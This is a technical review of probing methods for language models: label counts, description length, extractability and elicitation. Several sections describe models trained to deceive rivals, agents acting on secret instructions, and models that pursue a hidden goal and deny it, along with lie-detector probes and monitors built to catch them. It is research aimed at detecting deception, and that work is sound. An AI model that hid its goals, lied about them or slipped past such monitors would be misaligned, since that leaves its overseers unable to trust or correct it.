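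The ally-trained probes had about 350 examples each, so a shortage of labels didn't cause the failure. Identical labels also don't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the final layer, it often predicted the true bit perfectly at earlier layers.

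That agrees with a more hopeful result from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that linear probes on the middle layers usually extracted the model's knowledge regardless of its answer. Their best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. However, a researcher with only truthful examples cannot directly check which layer will behave this way.

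Jayabahu also found that most of the apparent difference between conditions can come from retraining the probe for each one. Llama-3.1-8B, with no special training, received 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained a new probe on the ally trials for each wording, and also applied a single frozen probe, trained under a fifteenth wording, to all 14. For one wording, both probes were perfect on unseen ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986. Across all 14 wordings, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

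Jayabahu acknowledges important limits to the experiment. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, twice as many as the others. No comparison used equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties. The prompt also states the secret bit, so a successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything that resembles a belief.

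In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably. Frozen probes trained on the stated bit also had trouble here, falling as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit in one model, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

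### Lie detectors and role-play

Published lie detectors have similar faults. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 responses from three models. In this dataset, a response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it.

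In the first test on Llama 3.3 70B, six of the eight probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. Every true answer in that test followed an ordinary system prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the prompts. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt, and the AUROC of one probe, which reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

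The researchers also built tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In the compliance test, the model is told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. The table compares four probes on Llama 3.3 70B by their training data. The last probe is the researchers' own.

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
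|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Probes trained on the smallest and largest sets failed the compliance test about equally badly, so adding more examples of the same kind did not help. It did help to include training prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer, as in the last row. For these prompts, the true answer disobeys the order and the false one obeys it, so the labels separate truth from obedience, much as the rival trials separated truth from the prescribed answer.

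The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed the training set with this fault in mind. The result on role-play is better evidence, because the training examples contained no such characters. But removing known shortcuts doesn't guarantee that a probe finds the intended property. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests built around known shortcuts, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The probe must be responding to some other property, which the researchers haven't identified.

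### A large dataset that seems to work

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a large and varied dataset. FIBS contains 163,016 conversations in 28 families, labelled by whether the model's last reply is a knowing falsehood. Many end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the dataset includes all four combinations of an honest or dishonest original answer with a "Yes" or "No" reply. "Yes" is a lie after a dishonest answer and true after an honest one, so a probe can't infer the label from the original answer or the final word alone. The researchers also controlled for the length of the conversation and the number of messages.

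They then tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the text of the agents' actions. A harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the models didn't have, which no one could do from the text alone. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, just above 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

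These results are good evidence that a probe can find something close to the intended property, even in situations unlike its training examples, but they don't show that it can do so with few labels. The training sets ranged from about 3,000 to 153,000 conversations, always with equal numbers from all 28 families, and performance on the agent tasks was still improving at the upper end.

### Variety and volume

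Earlier work had suggested that the variety of the examples matters more than their number. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA using Llama 2 7B. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where asking the model whether an answer was correct got 63%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. Accuracy on the same eight datasets, whose tasks were not among the 14, rose to about 70%. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

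Ten examples from each of 41 datasets is 410 labels, so this isn't quite few-shot learning, but the result suggests that a researcher with a fixed number of labels should spread them across many datasets. Variety seems to matter most for properties that take many forms. When Checkervarty cut the number of synthetic conversations from 590 to 80, the AUROC of instruction-following probes fell by 0.16 to 0.18 on the tests that involve drift or contradiction. The AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell by no more than 0.033 on any test.

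More varied examples don't always help. *Did you lie?* (2026) retrained a deception probe on more varied pairs of honest and deceptive examples and tested it on 31 models. Median accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. In the FIBS experiments, variety was the same at every training-set size, so the gains came from having more examples. These results are compatible if variety helps mainly when the new examples break an association that the old ones contained. Von Klinski and colleagues' extra examples broke an association with obedience, but examples on a new topic wouldn't help in this way if they kept the same hidden association.

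### Labels that don't appear in the count

The extra labels used for tuning can greatly affect the result. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that many "few-shot" results relied on large sets of held-out examples to choose prompts and training settings. They argued that these examples should be counted too, since the researcher could have trained on them.

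To measure how much the held-out examples help, the study used nine language models and up to 16 prompts for each type of factual question. It chose between the prompts using only five labelled examples, either by cross-validation (testing on each example in turn) or by the online code described earlier. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than those chosen with held-out examples, and only slightly better on average than prompts picked at random. Using up to 40 labelled examples brought no consistent improvement. When the same methods were used to choose training settings, they did no better than random choice on a set of eight language tasks.

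Schick and Schütze replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* that a method combining written instructions with fine-tuning can do well without held-out examples if configured correctly. They acknowledged that its performance depends on several design choices. A researcher may know from experience which choices work for a familiar kind of task, but is less likely to know this for a kind of knowledge nobody has probed before.

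The number of examples used to train a probe can also leave out labels used to choose its settings. Liu and colleagues trained on as few as ten examples per dataset, or 410 in total, but they used another 100 per dataset, or 4,100 in total, to choose which parts of the model to read. Reusing settings from earlier work takes fewer new labels but may also leave some uncounted. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for example, took the layer for their Gemma probes from earlier work that had compared layers.

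### Checking a low count

For Model A, the first step is to think of other properties that could produce the same labels. If many of the pairs match a European city with one in South America, a probe that recognises continents would get most of these right without any information about latitude. Testing the probe on pairs from the same country, such as Seville and Bilbao, would show this, because both cities are on the same continent. A control task wouldn't show it, because its made-up latitudes have no connection with continents.

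If the probe fails on such pairs, the researcher can add some to the training set and count again. The new count will probably be higher, but it is a better estimate for latitude. The count should include every label used to choose the settings. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with several different sets of 20 statements, since one set may contain no exceptions to a shortcut and another may contain three. If the researcher can change only the suspected property, as Klein did with opinions of the food, the change in the probe's score shows how much the probe depends on that property.

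The amount of checking needed depends on the claim. A probe that passes on pairs from the same country but gives reversed answers for "further north" has still found information about latitude, because its answers still distinguish the more southerly city from the other. It would support the claim that Model A holds that information, but not the claim that Model A represents whether a statement is true. A lie detector relies on the second claim, and the examples needed to check it are harder to get. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled cases of deception, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may not have any.

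## Does easily extracted information shape what a model does?

A probe can read latitude from Model A's activations, so the information is decodable, but the model doesn't use it to answer. A model uses information if changing that information would change what the model does. Safety testers care about which information a model uses now and which it will use after further training. Ease of extraction can help predict what a model will learn to use with further training, but it is a poor guide to what the model uses now.

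### Which feature a fine-tuned model learns to use

Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, BERT tends to predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut gives the right answer for 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap. But a better cue was available, since probes can also extract who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why a model would rely on the worse cue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*.

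They distinguished a target feature, which always determines the label, from a spurious feature, which often occurs with it. Some training examples had both features and some had neither. A varying share had only the spurious feature, and these counterexamples were evidence against the shortcut. The researchers then compared the description lengths of the two features, using the online code:

relative extractability = description length of spurious feature / description length of target feature

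A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract.

The first experiment used a small network that classified lists of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, its description length was 0.29 kilobits, slightly less than that of the spurious feature. The network made no errors even when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, its description length was 398 kilobits, and the network still relied on the spurious feature when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

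In the main experiment, a model had to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, and the sentences varied in 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model had an F1 score above 0.99. The table gives this share's rank correlation with relative extractability and with the description length of the target feature alone.

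| Model | Relative extractability | Target's description length |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with older word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |

The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The target's description length alone predicted this number much less well. So the number of examples a probe needs to extract a property doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model will use it. A researcher also needs the counts for shortcuts that would work on the training data. BERT and T5 could learn all 20 targets when tested on them separately, so a model may not use a feature that it could easily have learned.

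Lovering and colleagues computed the description lengths by training the whole model, so they measured how efficiently fine-tuning extracts a feature, which may differ from how efficiently a probe does. They also say they didn't show that extractability causes the model's choice of feature. That would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether the model then prefers it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the method to GPT-2 models trained with rewards, using ten pairs of features from sentiment and toxicity tasks, and found that the models tended to rely on the features that were easier to extract.

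### How the amount of data changes the choice

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* offers an explanation for this pattern. It treats a network as if it were choosing the feature with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to learn the feature + N × bits per label once learned

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to learn and leaves a cost of 0.3 bits per label, while the target takes 200 bits to learn and leaves 0.1. With 100 examples, the shortcut costs 50 bits and the target 210. With 2,000 examples, the shortcut costs 620 and the target 400. The two are equal at 900 examples. If more counterexamples raised the shortcut's cost to 0.5 bits per label, they would be equal at 450. Without any counterexamples, both features may predict the labels equally well, and then the one that is easier to learn is cheaper however much data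 there is.

The researchers tested this on small image networks that classified handwritten digits as above or below five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue. They used the online code to predict how many examples a network would need before it switched from one feature to another. Across their experiments, the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual switching points, although the switches were gradual.

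More data didn't always make the networks use the better feature. In a second version, the images had watermarks that predicted the labels very well but took many examples to memorise. With enough data, the networks relied less on the digit's shape and more on the watermarks, which would be useless on images from elsewhere. These networks had no earlier training, and the features were clearly separate, so the formula may be less accurate for a language model. The paper suggests that earlier training makes complex features easier to learn, so a model could adopt them after fewer examples.

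### Bias that disappears from the answers

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a shortcut became easier to extract from models that had stopped relying on it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ease of extraction reflected present use. The methods they studied train a second, weaker model to learn the shortcut, so that the main model can concentrate on examples where the shortcut fails. They trained linear probes on BERT to detect whether all the words of the second sentence in a pair appeared in the first.

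On MultiNLI, the compression ratio for word overlap was 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 in eight debiased models. Accuracy on sentences where overlap is misleading rose from 39% to between 53% and 75%. So the debiased models relied less on the shortcut, but a probe could extract it more easily. Strengthening the debiasing in one of the methods raised compression further.

In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, the models that resisted the shortcut better also tended to make it easier to extract. These correlations are weak evidence, because each comes from only six to eight models and none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On a second dataset, two methods were exceptions, lowering compression while still improving accuracy. One possible explanation for the main result is that a model has to detect word overlap to discount it. The model would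 then be using the information to avoid the error the tester was worried about.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, checked whether compression could predict the return of a bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using training data changed in various ways to reduce gender bias. They then retrained only the model's final classification layer on the original data. The measure of bias in the table is a correlation across occupations. It is high when the model recognises women more reliably than men in occupations with many women, and less reliably in occupations with few.

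| Change to the training data | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Repeat biographies to balance each occupation | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drop biographies to balance each occupation | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Remove names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies seemed to be the best method, but it left compression only slightly lower than in the untreated model, and most of the bias came back with retraining. Compression accounted for 5% of the variation in this measure of bias across models before retraining and 30% afterwards. Most of the other measures for this task changed in the same direction. But on one measure, which compares the actual occupations of men and women who receive the same prediction, the model trained on fewer biographies stayed far less biased than the untreated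 one.

In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, even before retraining. Ease of extraction can therefore track present behaviour when a researcher compares versions of the same model on a closely related task, but the occupation task shows that it doesn't always.

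Orgad and colleagues also trained a classification layer on balanced data without changing RoBERTa. The measure of bias in the table was only 0.15, although the activations still contained the same information as before. A probe on those activations would give the same description length whichever classification layer came after them. Similarly, two models could be identical up to the probed layer and differ in every layer above it. Any probe on that layer would give the same result for both models, even if only one of them used the property.

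### Information that a task never needed

A model can also hold information that was never useful for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference using only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object. The table gives probe accuracy for one of the networks, an LSTM that averages over the words. Chance is 50%.

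| Property | Mixed training data (%) | Property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on ordinary text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to 61–64%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in the training data.

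To ensure that the property couldn't help with the task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained a "c" at a random position, which had no bearing on the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, so training on a task doesn't reliably remove irrelevant information. Smaller networks kept less of it, which suggests that large networks may keep it because they have spare capacity. The experiments measured accuracy and not description length, so they don't show whether irrelevant information takes more labels to extract.

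### Removing a property from the activations

A more direct way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe could do little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they fed the altered last-layer activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

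Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
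| Detailed grammatical tag | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad grammatical tag | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest mismatch between what probes can extract and what the model uses is for phrase boundaries. Probes could detect them far better than guessing, but removing them didn't hurt word prediction at all. Removing grammatical tags, by contrast, caused much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because this version of BERT has only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random was almost as harmful as removing the relations.

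Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). But they compared only six properties, and raw accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from the probe's accuracy gives a rank correlation of 0.77 in the same table, which isn't statistically significant either. The experiment therefore shows that easily decoded information can go unused, but not that ease of extraction and use are unrelated in general.

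The researchers suggest that phrase boundaries may also have been useful in earlier layers. The text in this experiment had no hidden words, whereas BERT learned by predicting hidden words. When the researchers hid the words, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%.

### Interventions on recent models

The models in those experiments are small and old, but newer studies have found similar gaps between what a probe can read and what affects a model's behaviour. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes three levels of evidence. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on inputs like those the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the part of the input that the property depends on.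 It is steerable if editing the activations changes the model's actions in the same way as a real change in the input would.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler on Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer wrongly when judging factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features, then ranked the features by how strongly they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

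Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equally large set of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing a random set changed 1%. The shared features' larger effect isn't surprising, since the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. Many of the features most closely aligned with the probe had little effect on the answer, which is more informative. The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%). Removing the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False" and didn't make the model more accurate.

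Other studies steer the model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe could read the expertise of the model's audience almost perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction had no effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a probe on a Gemma model's activations could distinguish realised gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. The probe's direction worked on new kinds of prompt, but steering along it didn't reliably change how much risk the model took.

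Whether decodable information has causal influence can also vary between models and layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent which category a concept belongs to. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both decodability and causal influence, while in Qwen3 14B the information was often reasonably decodable but had little causal influence. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes trained on 500 examples distinguished spatial problems from logical ones at every layer of Chameleon-7B, but interventions were effective at only a few layers.

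Information can also affect behaviour where it is hard to extract. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the activations for individual objects, yet altering those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the activations for individual objects, but altering them had no effect on the answer.

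These studies compare the effects of interventions with a probe's accuracy or weights, not with the number of labels the probe needs. A more direct test would measure the description lengths of many properties in one large model, remove each property in turn, and check whether removing those with shorter description lengths changed the model's behavior more. Steering can also fail even when a model uses a property. The model may represent the property along several directions or in a curved shape, and the direction that best separates a probe's training examples may not be the one that later layers use.

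### Predicting the effect of further training

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Model A on a few hundred labelled statements about cities, where the correct answers depend on latitude. A probe on the model's activations needs only 20 labels to extract latitude, and only five to recognise continents. If continent also predicts most of the answers, the model will probably learn that shortcut rather than use latitude to answer correctly, unless the data includes enough counterexamples.

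The prediction is most reliable when the developer measures both properties on the model they plan to train, using similar examples and a similar training method. A count from a linear probe on one layer is less direct evidence, because fine-tuning can change every layer. To find out whether Model A already uses latitude for something else, such as planning a journey, the developer would have to alter that information in the activations and see whether the route changes.

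## Can the number of examples separate existing knowledge from new learning?

When fine-tuning improves a model's answers, it may have brought out an ability the model already had (elicitation) or taught it a new one (teaching). Both can produce the same rise in test scores, but they may require very different numbers of examples.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL) to measure this difference. A researcher records the model's log loss on each training example just before training on it. Training then continues for as long as it helps, often with several passes through the data, and the researcher measures the final model's average loss on new examples. The definition is

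EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The losses before training add up to the description length from the online code, with the whole model taking the place of the probe. Subtracting the final loss for every example removes the bits that even the finished model would need. What remains is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

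Suppose two models answer questions with four options. Both start at chance, with a loss of 2 bits, and end at 0.4 bits. Model F has a loss of 2 bits on each of its first five examples and 0.4 bits on every later one, so its EDL is 5 × 1.6 = 8 bits. Model G's loss falls steadily over 10,000 examples and averages 0.8 bits above its final value, so its EDL is 10,000 × 0.8 = 8,000 bits.

Neither zero-shot scores nor final scores can distinguish the two models, and description length distinguishes them only weakly. Sending all 10,000 labels takes 4,008 bits with Model F and 12,000 with Model G. The totals differ by only a factor of three because both include 4,000 bits for the final loss. EDL subtracts those bits, leaving 8 for Model F and 8,000 for Model G, a factor of a thousand.

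Dividing EDL by the gain in performance turns it back into a number of examples. Both models gain 1.6 bits per question, which gives 5 examples for Model F and 5,000 for Model G. Model G's figure is half of its 10,000 examples because EDL gives less weight to an example when the model is closer to its final performance.

Surplus description length uses a target loss instead of the final loss. Donoway and colleagues point out that this target is often unknown if it is the best loss the model could reach. EDL uses the loss the model did reach, so anyone with an ordinary training log and a test set can compute it.

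The drawback is that the reference point changes. If Model G's training stops after 1,000 examples, its loss is 1.84 bits and its EDL is only 80 bits, although it has learned very little. A low EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the model improved substantially. The table adds two models that don't improve at all.

| Case | Loss before (bits) | Loss after (bits) | Gain (bits) | EDL (bits) |
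|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model already does the task | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model F | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Model G | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8,000 |
| The model learns nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### What else changes the number

On average, EDL is zero or more as long as no training step is expected to raise the loss on new examples. This usually holds if the steps are small and training stops before the model overfits. Very large steps, or many passes through a small dataset, can leave the final model worse than it was on average during the first pass, which makes EDL negative.

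Chance also limits how small an EDL a researcher can detect. The standard deviation of the measured EDL grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the loss varies by about 1 bit from question to question, the total over 10,000 examples varies by about 100 bits, far more than Model F's EDL of 8 bits. With 20 examples, the total varies by only 4 or 5 bits, and averaging 25 such runs on different examples would reduce this to about 1 bit. Measuring a very small EDL therefore takes many short runs instead of one long one.

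EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a lower learning rate meant that Model F needed 50 examples instead of five, its EDL would be 80 bits, even though it started with the same knowledge. Models also usually train on many examples at once, which raises EDL because every label in a batch counts at the loss from before the update. With batches of 128, Model F's first batch would contribute 205 bits even if a single example were enough to bring out the ability.

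Donoway and colleagues call this dependence a feature, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. That is reasonable for studying training. But an inefficient procedure makes it harder to measure what the model knew beforehand, so for that purpose the measured EDL is best read as an upper bound. Comparing two models requires the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes.

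### Random labels and a choice between rules

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to explain what EDL measures. Some of their conclusions need correcting.

Random labels should give an EDL of zero. If each question gets one of four labels at random, each label takes 2 bits to encode during training, and new labels still take 2 bits afterwards. Shuffling the labels of a real dataset is therefore a useful check. But a model that memorises the random labels may also become confident about new questions, and it will be wrong about three quarters of them. If its final loss on new questions rises to 5 bits per label, 1,000 examples give an EDL of −3,000 bits. The proof that the average is zero excludes this case because it assumes that training doesn't make predictions on new examples worse.

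Another toy model explains how a single example could bring out an ability. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a language model might write "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already produce all three, so one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

In the formal version, a learner considers m rules equally likely and then sees an example whose label fits only one of them. Donoway and colleagues conclude that this label adds log₂ k bits to EDL, where k is the number of possible labels, while the learner gains log₂ m bits about the rule. But they also assume that the rules are spread evenly over the labels, with m/k rules predicting each one. If only one rule predicts the observed label, m/k must be 1, so m equals k and the two amounts are equal.

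They are also wrong that, without the even spread, one example can add at most the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m. Suppose that seven of eight rules predict "no" and one predicts "yes". The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so a "yes" adds 3 bits, although there are only two possible labels. Such surprises are rare, but averaged over both outcomes, this label gives 0.54 bits about the rule, and no yes-or-no label can give more than 1 bit on average. A label's mutual information with the rule can never exceed the label's entropy, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong to write that it can be large even when the entropy is small.

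The main idea still holds after these corrections. Three well-chosen yes-or-no labels can pick one rule out of eight, and that rule then improves every later answer. Three labels are enough only because the model had already narrowed the possibilities to eight.

### Rare questions, many concepts and the format of answers

If a rule saves 1 bit per question but applies to only 1% of questions, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. Donoway and colleagues conclude that rare abilities contribute little to EDL. This is true of EDL per example but not of total EDL. If the model needs five relevant examples to learn the rule, they add about 5 bits to the total whether they are the first five examples or are scattered among the first 500. A tester who cares about a rare ability should use only questions that need it, because averaging over all questions would hide the gain.

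For a subject with many separate parts, they assume K concepts that come up equally often. The model has a high loss on a concept until it has seen one example of it, and a loss that is lower by Δ bits from then on. After n examples, a share of about e^(−n/K) of the concepts remains unseen, and this leads to

EDL ≈ KΔ · (1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K))

The table gives the result for 1,000 concepts and a saving of 1 bit.

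| Training examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 90 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.26 |
| 1,790 | 534 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 960 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

As the dataset grows, EDL per example rises, peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept and then falls. Donoway and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of teaching. In elicitation, they expect EDL per example to fall as examples are added.

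They also write that total EDL accelerates as the number of examples approaches K ln K, roughly how many it takes to see every concept, but their own formula contradicts this. For 1,000 concepts, K ln K is about 6,900, but the acceleration ends at 1,000 examples, and by 6,900 EDL has reached 99% of its final value. EDL would accelerate that late only if the model couldn't improve at the task at all until it had seen every concept.

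The formula also suggests that the two signatures differ in degree. For a model that lacks 1,000 concepts, the curve peaks at 1,790 examples. For a model that lacks only five, it peaks at about nine, so a researcher whose smallest training set has 100 examples will see only the fall. A curve that only falls therefore shows that the model lacked few concepts relative to the size of the smallest training set, but it may still have lacked some.

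The last toy model separates the format of an answer from its content. Suppose a model knows no chemistry and tends to reply to multiple-choice questions with whole sentences, so its loss on the correct letter is 6 bits. After ten examples it always replies with one of the four letters, and its loss is 2 bits, which is chance. Its EDL is 40 bits, its loss has dropped sharply, and EDL per example falls from then on. This looks like elicitation, but the model still knows no chemistry. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. Here, comparing only the probabilities of the four letters would give a loss of 2 bits throughout and an EDL of zero.

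### Experiments with known starting points

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to real language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example often unlocked a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

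Donoway and colleagues describe these companion experiments, which used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator. They then measured how much information it needed for a related task that it would otherwise have had to learn from scratch. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew the model had it beforehand, which is uncertain in most studies of latent knowledge.

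This shows that relevant knowledge lowers EDL. An easy task or a change of format can lower it too, so a low EDL isn't necessarily due to relevant knowledge. A factor of 10 is also small compared with the differences that changing the learning rate or batch size can cause, so the result is useful mainly for comparisons that use the same procedure.

### Counting parameters

Researchers can also limit how much of the model they train. If training a few parameters is enough to bring out an ability, those parameters can't contain much of it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and full fine-tuning this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed as much as 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The relationship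 between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve across tasks, model families and sizes.

A parameter stored in 16 bits can carry at most 16 bits of information, so 100 parameters can carry at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 at most 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. These are upper bounds because a better choice of parameters might need fewer of them, and training rarely uses a parameter's full capacity. The paper presents the parameter count as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

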